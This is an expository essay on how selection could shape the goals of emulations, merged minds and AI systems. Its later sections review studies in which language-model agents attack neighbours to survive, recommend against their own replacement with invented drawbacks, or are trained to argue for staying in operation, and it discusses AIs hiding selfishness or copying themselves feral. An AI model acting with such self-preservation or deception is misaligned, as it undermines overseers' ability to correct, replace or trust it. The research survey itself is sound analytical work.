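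Copying would continue until emulations earned barely enough to rent their hardware. Suppose self-concerned emulations have reached that point, earning $1 an hour and spending all of it on rent. A superorganism that gets 10% more work from the same hardware can offer $1.10. The self-concerned emulations can't match this, so they lose their hardware unless they have savings or somebody supports them. Competition for hardware would therefore shift the population toward superorganisms even if no self-concerned emulation changed its mind about death.

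Shulman extends the argument to war between two powers, each able to destroy the other completely with a first strike, although retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Self-concerned citizens would each face a 90% chance of death. For a superorganism, Shulman says, the loss would resemble everyday deletion, because it could use the spoils to buy new hardware and restore its members. If its population doubled every two weeks, it would recover in less than seven weeks. This probably understates the damage. Its members may be easy to replace, but its factories and data centres are not, and a third power could attack before it had rebuilt them. But even if a superorganism never struck, it could threaten to do so more credibly than a rival with self-concerned citizens.

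### Workers who accept death

Hanson made a similar forecast about individual emulations. In a 2010 passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The next step in evolution?*, he imagines investors making trillions of copies of a few dozen suitable people and selecting among trillions of ways to adjust each one. The successful emulations would coordinate well at work, accept long hours, near-subsistence wages and death, and have little interest in children.

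This seems to contradict Hanson's prediction that our descendants will simply value having more descendants. But an emulation multiplies when somebody pays for another copy, and time spent raising a child doesn't make the emulation more employable. Selection would therefore weaken the human desire for children while increasing the number of copies. A desire for descendants in the abstract might still evolve if selection lasted long enough.

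Hanson thought that some emulations' desires would really change, but that at first most would rely on "strong delusory self-control". An emulation relying on self-control might badly want to live and still go to its deletion. Employers looking only at its work couldn't tell it from one that didn't care about surviving, and at first selection would do little to favour either. Selection would favour the indifferent one only if self-control took effort or sometimes failed.

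Hanson also doubts that employers need superorganisms. In his reply to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias, 2011), he argues that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the same gains. An emulation could agree before copying that the copy will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for hardware, and the copy would remember agreeing. Hanson expects some selection for minds that accept such deals peacefully, but much less than real devotion to a group would require.

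Contracts have to be enforced if a copy changes its mind, though, which is expensive when copies live for only an hour, and loyal copies would avoid that expense. Hanson answers that a society of emulations would need to enforce property rights anyway, to stop unrelated copies from stealing from or enslaving each other, so enforcing them within a lineage would add little to the cost. If he is right, copies could be widely deleted even if they feared death as much as ordinary humans do.

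### Laws, volunteers and loyalty

Shulman acknowledges that governments could regulate the market, for example by forbidding the deletion of a copy that objects. But like Bostrom, he thinks countries with fewer such rules could pull ahead. How much this matters depends on the speed of growth. If one economy doubles every three weeks and a rival that starts at the same size doubles every four, the first is about 20 times as large after a year. If they double every 15 and 20 years instead, the gap after a year is about 1%, which leaves time to negotiate. Shulman expects doubling times of weeks. He makes an exception for a singleton strong enough to control selection everywhere.

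The argument also depends on finding suitable people to scan. One willing person could be copied into billions of workers, so most people's attitudes might not matter. If one person in a million would accept repeated deletion, there are about 8,000 candidates alive today. But employers would also want skill. If only one person in 10,000 is good enough at a given job, and skill is unrelated to attitudes to deletion, the expected number of people who are both willing and skilled enough is about 0.8. Employers would then have to accept less skilled volunteers or train their copies to care less about dying. Volunteers might also misjudge how they would react, since someone who expects to wake up as the surviving copy may feel differently on waking up as the one with an hour left.

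Stable loyalty may be the most doubtful assumption. If each copy had a 0.1% chance per day of turning against the group, about 31% of a workforce that ran for a year without replacement would turn. If fresh copies took over every morning, only 0.1% would turn on any given day, but they couldn't build on what was learned the day before. The group could save a copy that had learned something useful, but it would also save any change in that copy's values. Hanson adds that copies may adapt to different jobs in ways that nobody can combine into a single mind, so a group that keeps returning to one template may innovate less. He also suspects that evolution has already made humans about as loyal to their teams as they can be without losing something else, such as mental agility.

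Hanson points out that the parts of an organism or firm share values more closely than the members of a species or nation do, which suggests that shared values become harder to maintain as groups grow. He accepts that emulations might form somewhat larger loyal groups than people do, but sees no reason to expect loyalty on the scale of a civilisation. The comparison may not fully apply to copies, since no nation has ever consisted of copies of one person. But identical copies are vulnerable in a way that nations are not, because an argument or software flaw that can turn one of them against the group can probably turn them all.

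### Cancer

Millidge thinks that empires have stopped growing largely because rulers had to depend on generals and officials with ambitions of their own. A pharaoh could lose the throne to the general he sent to conquer a province. A mind that could send a copy of itself would avoid much of this problem, and Millidge compares the larger minds such copies might form to the first multicellular animals. These larger minds would also be vulnerable to what Millidge calls "mind cancer", in which some of the minds inside the larger one begin to reproduce for themselves.

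*Cancer and intercellular cooperation* (2017) considers cancer in relation to the major evolutionary transitions. A cancer cell partly reverses one of these, the transition from single cells to multicellular bodies. It divides when the body doesn't need it to, and its descendants compete with healthy cells for food and space. Selection within the body favours it, although it may kill the body it depends on.

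According to *Multicellularity in animals*, biologists often say that a body's cells can fully depend on each other only if the body develops from a single cell and separates its reproductive cells early and strictly from all the others. A body cell that cheats then has little chance of passing on its genes to future generations.

Shulman's superorganism would meet both conditions. Each day's workers would all be new copies of the same saved mind. If a worker came to love its own life, the feeling would disappear that evening and no later copy would inherit it. The group would have to guard the saved mind, because any change to it would spread to every later copy.

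The system fails if a worker escapes deletion, and the workers most likely to try are those that have begun to care about living. An escaped worker could multiply as quickly as any other mind eager to copy itself. Most tumours die with the body they grow in, apart from a few contagious ones such as those of Tasmanian devils, but a runaway emulation could outlive its group by moving to other hardware. It would have to steal that hardware or pay for it in a market where superorganisms could outbid it. If it succeeded, its descendants would be free-living minds that wanted to survive, and selection would favour those best at avoiding deletion. Millidge regards aligning a larger mind's members with its goals as the larger mind's defence against cancer, and a superorganism would need that defence for as long as its workers could want to live.

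## Could separate minds merge, and whose goals would the merged mind have?

A superorganism has to guard against its own members, since any of them might develop different goals. The members could remove this danger by becoming a single mind. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes how two people might merge by connecting their brains until each could consciously recall whatever the other could. The merged mind might have one stream of conscious thought or several. In a more limited merger, the two people would remain separate and exchange information only occasionally.

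### Reasons to merge

Sotala and Valpola imagine an economist who merges with a physicist and notices that something in economics resembles something in physics, which neither could have seen alone. The physicist could have explained the physics in conversation, but only if one of them already suspected it was relevant.

Merging would also end free-riding. Suppose each of a thousand minds can do a job that takes 1 unit of effort and produces 5 units of benefit, shared equally among them. The mind that does the job gets back only 0.005 units, so if it cares only about its own share, it will leave the work to others. A merged mind would put in all the effort and receive all the benefit, so it would do every such job.

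Once two minds have fully merged, neither can betray the other. But they need a good deal of trust beforehand, because each opens all its memories to the other, including secrets other people have confided. Sotala and Valpola also warn that an enemy might create a flawed mind purely to join a merger and damage it.

### Connecting two brains

The proposal relies on an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Each person would first get an exocortex and spend months or years learning to use it. Some of their memories and thinking would gradually move into it, much as memories that form in one part of the brain later move to another. Engineers would then link the two exocortices. If these used a standard interface, strangers could connect as easily as people who share a language can talk.

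Sotala and Valpola think this could work because most of the cortex seems to process different kinds of information using variations of one general method. When experimenters rerouted signals from young animals' eyes to the area that normally handles sound, that area learned to process vision. Neighbouring areas also influence how each other interpret events, and the interpretation with the most support wins. An exocortex that took part in this process would tend to attend to the same things as the rest of the brain.

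The best evidence about joining brains comes from split-brain patients. To control severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that connects the brain's two halves. In most people the left half controls speech and the right hand, while the right half controls the left hand. In a classic experiment, researchers show the word "hot" to the right half of a patient's brain and "dog" to the left. The patient says "dog" but draws a fire with the left hand, and never reports a hot dog. Sotala and Valpola infer that the operation leaves two conscious minds, and that connecting two brains would combine their minds into one.

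Researchers disagree about whether split-brain patients have two minds. Yair Pinto and colleagues studied patients who could respond with either hand to things on either side, and argued that each was still one conscious agent with divided perception. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, found no such unity in three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. In one test, they touched a woman's fingers and asked her to show where. She was right 26 times out of 26 when she answered with the same hand, but only 4 times out of 30 with the other, which is no better than guessing. When they put an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing.

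A fourth patient had kept about one centimetre of the corpus callosum, at the back. Fibres in that region mainly serve vision, so Bekir and colleagues expected him to combine only what he saw across the two halves of his brain. Instead, he performed about equally well within and across the halves on every test, including ten out of ten for touch with either hand.

A merger might therefore need far fewer connections than a whole corpus callosum provides. But the halves of this man's brain had grown up together, and the remaining fibres had about six years after the operation to take on new functions. Two adults' brains would have to learn from the beginning what each other's signals mean.

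Sotala and Valpola guess that a merger would need at least millions of connections. They cite a 96-electrode implant that let a paralysed person control a robotic hand. An implant with a hundred times as many electrodes would still have one for every 20,000 or more fibres in the corpus callosum. Uploads wouldn't need electrodes, since two emulated brains on one computer could be connected with software alone. Someone would still have to work out which connections produced a sane mind, though a lineage willing to test and delete many copies could find out faster.

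### Averaging two AI models

AI developers already merge models in a more limited sense, by averaging the corresponding weights of two neural networks of the same design to make a third. This often works if both networks started as copies of one model and were then trained on different tasks, and the new network may do both tasks fairly well.

Averaging can fail completely when the networks started training from different weights. Consider a tiny network that removes the minus sign from a number, turning both 3 and −3 into 3. One of its two units multiplies the input by 1, and the other multiplies it by −1. Each unit passes on its result only if it is positive, and the network adds up whatever they pass on. A second network does the same thing with its units in the opposite order. Averaging the two combines units with opposite weights, so each new unit multiplies its input by (1 − 1)/2, which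 is 0, and the new network outputs 0 for every input.

Even a successful average combines only what training has stored in the weights. A user's name that a model learned during a conversation is normally in the text of that conversation, not in the weights, so the new network won't have it. The two original models also don't gain access to each other's thoughts. They can keep running as before alongside the new one, which makes averaging more like having a child than like merging.

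The new network's goals are also hard to predict. If one model always protected forests and the other always sold timber, the averaged network might do either or something else, because a network does not store its goals as a list that developers can combine.

### Adding up goals

Minds that could choose the goals of their merged successor would have to agree on a compromise. Economists call an arrangement Pareto-optimal if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, restate for machines that serve several people, says what such an arrangement looks like when the parties agree about how likely each outcome is. The machine must act as if it were maximising a weighted sum of their utilities:

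U = w_A U_A + w_B U_B

Here U_A and U_B measure how well an outcome satisfies each party, and the weights w_A and w_B are fixed numbers that add up to 1.

Suppose the forest's guardian (A) and the mind that calculates pi (B) want the same valley and plan to merge. Under option X, the forest keeps the whole valley. Under option Y, computers replace the forest. Under option Z, a smaller set of computers is built on the bare rock above the trees.

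| Option | Value to the guardian | Value to the pi calculator | Sum with equal weights | Sum with 0.8 on the guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Z | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

With equal weights, the merged mind chooses Z. Both parties prefer this to tossing a coin between X and Y, which would be worth 5 to each on average. With a weight of 0.8 on the guardian's goal, the merged mind chooses X, and the pi calculator gets nothing. The choice switches from Z to X at a weight of 0.7, where the two options have the same weighted total.

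Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Giving all the weight to the guardian is also Pareto-optimal, since any change would leave the guardian worse off. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that real parties will compare any deal with what they could get without one. If the guardian expects 8 on its own and the pi calculator expects 1, the guardian will reject Z. It would accept a weight of 0.7 and a promise to choose X with a probability of one third and Z otherwise. This deal is worth 8 to the guardian and about 4.7 to the pi calculator, much more than the 1 the pi calculator expects on its own.

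Competition can shape a merged mind's goals before the merger happens. A mind that expects its rivals to defeat it has little to bargain with, and may accept a very small weight for its goals in the merged mind. Each party also has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do without merging, unless the other can inspect its mind.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

Fixed weights are no longer enough if the parties have different beliefs. In an example from Critch and Russell, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, but both would like the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, because each then expects 27 (90% of 30), compared with 20 from sharing.

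Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal machine must settle such bets automatically. It uses each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that party, and it multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to what the machine has since observed.

The guardian and the pi calculator could use the same rule. Suppose they start with equal weights but disagree about whether a distant star will flare next year. The guardian thinks the chance is 80%, and the pi calculator thinks it is 20%. If the star flares, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the guardian's goal now has 80% of the weight and the merged mind chooses X. If the star does not flare, it chooses Y. Each party expects this arrangement to be worth 8, more than the 7 it would get from Z.

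Over a long life, even small differences in predictive skill would matter a great deal. If one party assigned 60% probability to each event that occurred and the other assigned 50%, the first party's goal would have about 99% of the weight after 25 observations. The other party's goal would then have almost no influence, even though both had agreed to the rule. The weights change in the same way as shares of a population under selection, with accurate prediction in place of fast copying.

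This result holds only if the parties still disagree after each learns what the other believes. Minds that pooled all their memories would have the same evidence and might soon agree about most things, in which case the weights would stop changing. Critch suggests that a party might also give up some of its weight in exchange for the other's information.

Critch and Russell note that the parties must still be willing to honour the deal once they know who has won. For example, Bob might try to unplug the robot when he sees a red cake. If Alice and Bob had merged completely, no separate Bob would be left to object.

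A link between two brains might not produce the result that the parties would have reason to agree on. Sotala and Valpola think that merging could create new preferences that nobody anticipated. The parties might also find that they had agreed less than they thought. For example, two minds might merge to promote communism, study it together, and discover that one favours Lenin's version and the other Mao's. They might then want to separate.

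### Goals that outlast their owners

A merger could end both minds as individuals while preserving their goals. The guardian and the pi calculator value their own survival only as a means to their goals, so for them merging would resemble handing over to a trusted successor, except that the successor would also serve another mind's goals.

The uploaded mathematician, who has always feared death, would first want to know whether merging meant dying. If Albert and Bob merged into "Albob" (Sotala and Valpola's name), Albob would remember both lives and might feel like both men. Under some theories of personal identity, both men would survive, while under others a new person would have replaced them. A mind that strongly wanted to keep its identity would probably refuse to merge. It might send a copy instead, but the copy would start with the same fear and might also refuse.

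### How large could a merged mind be?

Millidge thinks that AI systems might form "super-minds" far larger than any individual, since they could exchange thoughts directly instead of compressing them into words. No mind would willingly join one that ignored everything it cared about, so Millidge expects a super-mind's values to be some combination of its members' values. The values with the broadest appeal would spread most. Millidge compares them to liberalism, which lets people with different beliefs cooperate in large societies. But this outcome depends on members having a real choice, because a mind with nowhere else to go might join on almost any terms.

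The speed of light limits how large a mind can grow without slowing down. Light takes about 42 milliseconds to travel a distance equal to the Earth's diameter. Some human brains work with similar delays. *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy* pools fifty years of experiments comparing how quickly people respond to a signal when one half of the brain handles both the signal and the response with how quickly they respond when the signal has to cross between the halves. It reports that crossing adds 36 to 61 milliseconds in people with a completely severed corpus callosum, longer than in healthy people. They still think at an ordinary pace, and Millidge suggests that a mind the size of the Earth could think about as fast as a human.

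A mind spread over a Dyson sphere, a shell of machinery around a star, might have only one thought every few minutes. If the shell were as wide as the Earth's orbit, light would take nearly 17 minutes to cross it. In that time, a local processor running at a billion steps a second would complete about a trillion steps. Most of the thinking would therefore happen locally, and the mind as a whole might behave more like a society than one person.

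Delays between stars would be much longer. Alpha Centauri is more than four light-years away, so a question and its answer would take over eight years. A mind that wanted to settle there would have to send a successor and trust it to keep the same goals. Millidge concludes that how far any set of values can spread depends on how slowly the successors' values drift. A mind that expected its successors to drift too far would have no reason to send them.

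### Would merging be good for those who merged?

*In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (Danaher and Petersen, 2020) argues that a hivemind might be desirable, though many people find the idea horrifying. It describes two ways people can be united. In rational unity, they share beliefs, intentions and plans, as couples and companies do to some extent. In phenomenological unity, they share experiences, as they would if a grandmother could watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes. Both kinds come in degrees, and at the extreme the individuals dissolve irreversibly into the group.

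Danaher and Petersen argue that closer union between minds would serve things people already value. We want to know those we love from the inside, but can do so only in part. We depend on large teams to solve problems that no individual could. We admire impartiality, but find it difficult because we care so much about ourselves. Many people find meaning in belonging to something larger than themselves, and a hivemind would make them literally part of it.

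Danaher and Petersen also suggest that joining a hivemind could be a practical way to live longer, since companies can long outlive their founders. Yet they compare joining the most extreme kind to voluntary euthanasia, because it would end the individual self. These claims are consistent only if the person joining wants to prolong something other than that self, such as some of their experiences or projects.

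The philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that someone with one body must act as one agent, because that body can follow only one plan at a time. Danaher and Petersen reply that technology could remove this constraint by joining bodies or brains. Another objection is that communist and nationalist regimes sacrificed individuals to the group, with terrible results. Danaher and Petersen answer that those regimes were not trying to create a group mind, and that much of the suffering came from forcing people to take part.

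Danaher and Petersen therefore insist on consent, at least until the transition is well advanced. Critics may say that nobody can validly consent to losing their autonomy, any more than to becoming a slave. Danaher and Petersen think the cases differ because a slave loses the freedom to act as an individual but keeps the sense of being one, whereas someone who dissolves into a hivemind loses both. They recommend trying a looser union, which members could remain free to leave, before doing anything irreversible.

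But a trial merger might change what a person wants, so their agreement to go further would be partly a result of the trial itself. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023), in *Merging Minds*, observe that connections between brains might give people new desires whose origin is unclear. *When Two Become One* also raises the dangers of manipulation and lost mental privacy, and the question of what doctors should do when a patient's interests before a merger conflict with those afterwards. A person could leave instructions in advance, but these might be of limited use if the merged patient no longer wanted them followed.

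Merging could also destroy useful differences. If three minds judge a question independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If merging makes them reason alike, they will make the same mistakes and be right only 80% of the time. A merged mind could limit this loss by keeping several separate streams of thought. Danaher and Petersen count a union of even two people as a hivemind, so a world of many small hiveminds could stay varied even if the members of each became alike.

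### Selection among merged minds

If every mind joined a single merged mind, selection between minds would stop because there would be no others to compete with. Millidge thinks all minds could join if joining became more attractive than staying out. But selection could continue inside the merged mind, in a form Millidge calls "mind cancer".

If several merged minds existed, selection could act on them as wholes. A merged mind that only absorbed others would grow without reproducing. But if it also divided or copied itself, and its offspring inherited its ways of attracting members, the types that recruited and divided fastest would spread. The individuals who joined would no longer compete with one another, but they would be part of a merged mind that competed with others.

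Millidge suggests that minds might merge temporarily, as slime mould cells do when they gather into a single body to reproduce and then scatter to live alone again. Selection would then keep acting on the individual minds, favouring those that gained the most from each union, so each would have a reason not to contribute everything it had. In some slime moulds, a portion of the cells die forming a stalk that lifts the others up as spores. A mind that planned to leave a union would likewise need some guarantee that it would be one of the survivors.

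Sotala and Valpola expect that, if merging makes minds more productive, selection will favour minds that don't care about preserving their identity. They compare such minds to bacteria, which pick up useful genes from one another without protecting any "genetic identity". After enough exchanges, merged minds might form something like Bostrom's "functional soup", in which only their core goals would distinguish them.

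They also consider which goals would then prevail. They argue that a mind that wants only to replicate has a definite advantage over one that must protect a particular landmark. But a mind whose goal is easy to satisfy is a more attractive partner to merge with. A mind devoted to Finland's economy could merge fairly easily with one devoted to Sweden's, because helping one country need not hurt the other.

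The replicator's advantage may also be smaller than it seems. Suppose two merged minds each start with 100 units of resources, and whatever they invest grows by 10% in each generation. The replicator invests everything, while the guardian first spends 1 unit per generation on guarding a forest. After n generations, the replicator has 100 × 1.1ⁿ units and the guardian has 89 × 1.1ⁿ + 11. However long they grow, the replicator never holds more than about 53% of their combined resources, because 1 unit becomes a trivial fraction of what the guardian has. If the guardian instead spent 1% of its resources on computing digits of pi in every generation, its share would eventually shrink towards nothing. Limited goals could therefore survive inside a growing merged mind much more easily than goals that require ever more resources, although even a small fixed use of resources could matter again once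 there was no room left to grow.

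## What do present AI systems show?

Researchers can already test how language models behave when threatened with shutdown or replacement. If a model pleads with its operator not to shut it down, it might be imitating people, who wrote most of its training text and mostly don't want to die. It might want to finish its task, or it might be playing a character that the situation seems to call for. Or it might have a settled preference for continuing to exist, which would affect its choices across many situations and roles. Only the last of these closely resembles the survival goal that forecasters expect posthuman minds to have, although any of them could cause the operator trouble.

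In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to switch them off, though critics think conflicting instructions may explain this, as Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues note in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026).

### A simulated world with energy and death

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents run by language models on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays still, and gains 50 when it finds food. It can also share energy, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to create a new agent. An agent dies if its energy falls below zero. The agents receive these rules but no instruction to survive or reproduce.

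When food was plentiful, agents run by GPT-4o-mini reproduced so often that their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this reflects an intrinsic drive to reproduce. But the sample prompt they publish lists the agent's descendants and gives its age in "steps survived", which might suggest a video game in which a good player stays alive and multiplies. Reproducing was also one of six actions the agent had to choose from each turn, so an agent that chose at random would have reproduced about a sixth of the time whenever it had enough energy.

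In a harsher test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food, so an attack could only delay the winner's starvation. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in half of theirs. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83% of trials.

The researchers then added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's change as a sign that its earlier aggression came from a real survival instinct, presumably because an agent that wanted to live would be less aggressive once it learned that it was only playing a game. But the sentence could equally have changed which character the model was playing. There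 were also probably only six trials per condition, since all the percentages are multiples of a sixth. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five trials without the sentence and in one with it. If the sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to go north and collect some treasure. When the way was safe, seven of the eight models always obeyed. When it led through poison, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku obeyed in only a third of trials. Their disobedience could be self-preservation or pursuit of the task, because the prompt warned that an agent stepping on poison would "die soon", and a dead agent can't collect treasure. Obedience is easier to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked its neighbour in half the trials when it was starving, yet it walked into the poison every time it was told to.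 Whatever made it attack was weaker than its tendency to follow instructions.

### Preferences that models report

A settled preference should show up consistently in many different choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this kind of consistency by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked about each pair several times, in both orders, and assumed that the value a model puts on an outcome varies randomly around an average. The chance that it prefers x to y is then

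P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where μ is an outcome's average value, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If x's average is higher by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. Larger models fitted this pattern better. The largest also rarely went in circles by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, which happened in under 1% of the triples sampled.

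Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted values to work out how much of one thing a model would trade for another. In GPT-4o's fitted values, its own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American. They measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, which combine the length and quality of a life, but it's hard to say what a year of healthy life would be for a language model. GPT-4o may also have answered the way an AI character in a story would.

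They also tested whether the models had an interest in reproduction. They described futures in which an AI replicates, and scored each by multiplying the copy's similarity to the model by the reproductive benefit, much as Hamilton's rule multiplies relatedness (r) by benefit (b). The scores correlated moderately with the models' preferences, above 50% for some models. Another test described futures in which one of the model's own preferences had reversed. The larger the model, the more it tended to dislike reversals of its stronger preferences. We would expect this from Bostrom's argument about goal preservation, although Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that present models actively resist such changes.

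Choosing between two options takes a model no effort, so *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. It measured the preferences of seven models by the same method, and these measurements predicted about 94% of the choices held back for checking. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund either something the model had ranked high or something it had ranked low.

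Judges who did not know what the sponsor had promised chose the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could do better work, because entries written after an explicit plea to do well won 76.8% of comparisons. The prizes were policies and the lives of people or animals, never the model's own survival, so a model might still work harder to save itself. But the experiment shows that a model can rank outcomes consistently when asked and still work no harder for the ones it prefers.

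### Judging one's own replacement

Migliarini and colleagues tested self-preservation through models' recommendations rather than their self-reports. They asked 23 models whether a company should replace its AI system with one that scored up to five percentage points higher on average. Each of the 1,000 scenarios had two versions with the same scores. The prompt told the model that it was the current system in one version and the proposed replacement in the other. The "self-preservation rate" is the share of scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the current system in the first version and replacing it in the second.

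The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models with high rates often invented drawbacks to switching when they were the system in use, but dismissed the same drawbacks when they were the replacement.

A model could also get a high score by arguing for whichever side it is assigned, as a lawyer does for a client. The models changed sides as soon as the prompt changed their role, which fits role-play better than a settled attachment to their own existence. But facing removal distorted their judgement more than being the replacement did. When the researchers asked models to decide as outsiders, the verdicts mostly matched those they gave as the replacement. The models with the highest rates departed from their outsider verdicts mainly when they faced removal. This could still be imitation, since stories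 in which somebody resists being replaced are common in human writing.

Reasoning before answering reduced the effect. One Qwen model had a rate of 76.6%, compared with 33.2% for a related version trained to reason at length. Reasoning may reduce the influence of a model's role on how it compares the scores, or it may help the model detect a test and give the expected answer. Telling the reasoning version that it was being evaluated lowered its rate to 19.7%, but the same statement barely changed the other version's rate.

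Models also objected less to successors that resembled them. Describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one lowered the self-preservation rate by about 9 points in the ordinary Qwen model and 17 in the reasoning one. In a test with real product names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 27%. Gemini might have favoured its own model family or played the part of a loyal Google product. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any challenger, including some with worse scores, so its low self-preservation rate may reflect deference more than good judgement.

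Hao and Ho found a stronger interest in successors among the models they had trained to identify with a family, a goal or a set of preferences. They told each model that no backup of it would remain and let it choose its successor. In at least 94% of cases, it chose one that carried on whatever it identified with, and it very rarely chose one that merely shared its beliefs about identity. The original models followed the same pattern when asked about their preferences, so the extra training did not create it.

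### Learning about AI from stories

If models imitate their training text, changing that text should change their behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a language model from scratch, with different amounts and kinds of text about AI. They gave each version thousands of scenarios with one acceptable action and one harmful one. The harmful action was usually avoiding shutdown, gaining resources, secretly making a successor loyal to the model's values, or something else that would serve many different goals.

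| Text about AI in the training data | Harmful choices on topics the added text covered | Harmful choices on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The added examples made up only about 1% of the training text. All four versions then received the same further training in following instructions and avoiding harm. When also prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on examples of well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. The version trained on extra examples of bad behaviour also behaved better than the ordinary one, so later training can change how earlier training text affects a model's behaviour.

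These results are strong evidence for imitation, although Tice and colleagues do not report self-preservation separately. They also suggest that the model may be copying what people expect of AI, not only the human fear of death. By contrast, *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer prompts increased talk of self-preservation in 10 of 12 models, and explains this as models repeating the pleading and fear in human writing.

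A preference learned by imitation can still be settled, since a child can become honest by copying honest parents. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers deliberately trained to argue for their own continued operation. Some of the training answers gave only practical reasons, such as the work that a shutdown would interrupt, while others gave the model a personal stake in continuing. In tests on 36 new scenarios, including lockouts and migrations to other systems, training on the answers with the most explicit personal stake produced the strongest self-preservation. Training can therefore produce a tendency that extends well beyond its examples, and the wording of those examples affects how far it extends.

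### Breeding or natural selection?

Developers keep some models, build on them and retire the rest, so selection could shape later models whatever goals today's models have. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that this process will favour selfish models. AI systems vary, some do better than others, and developers copy the features of successful systems, so Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold. Natural selection usually favours selfish creatures over those that are altruistic towards other species, and Hendrycks expects the same of AI.

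*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's argument, calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps people build a more intelligent system that they understand less well, even if it does so only because they asked. Selection could therefore make selfish traits common even if no AI cares about its own survival.

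Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the same conditions, yet people have bred many of them to be gentle and obedient, and a dog that bites its owner is unlikely to leave puppies. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. In the wild, a creature that looks after itself tends to leave more offspring, but a breeder can select for any trait. Developers decide which AI systems to copy and release, so Boudry and Friederich consider AI domesticated.

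Boudry and Friederich think AI evolves less like wild animals in other ways too. Engineers foresee some effects of their changes, redesign whole systems at once and borrow ideas from rivals. A useful trait can therefore spread even if the lineage that produced it does no better than others. They do not claim that domesticated AI must be safe, since people also breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

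A breeder can select only for observable behaviour. An AI that already wanted to survive might understand this and act tame until it was safe to stop. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They add that selection would have to build up selfishness gradually over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but the experiments on training text suggest that a model could learn a first trace of self-preservation from stories. Selection would then only have to favour models that hid it well.

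Customers also help select which AI systems spread. Heylighen argues that technologies spread when they satisfy their users' preferences, which gives developers a reason to make AI obliging. But what users like can also help an AI to persist. In 2025, some chatbot users reported characters that encouraged them to share prompts online, so that other people could bring out the same character in their own chats. Characters that persuaded more people to share them would leave more copies, and the copies could vary as users edited the prompts. A character could multiply this way without any desire to, like the bookkeeping program that businesses keep copying. No company would have chosen which characters spread, so they would be rather like house cats, which Boudry and Friederich call incompletely domesticated because most choose their own mates.

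### When AI controls its own copying

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for computers and money. Selection might well then favour those that resist being switched off. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three want people to keep complete control of AI reproduction, partly because AI could pass on improvements it had acquired or designed instead of relying on lucky mutations.

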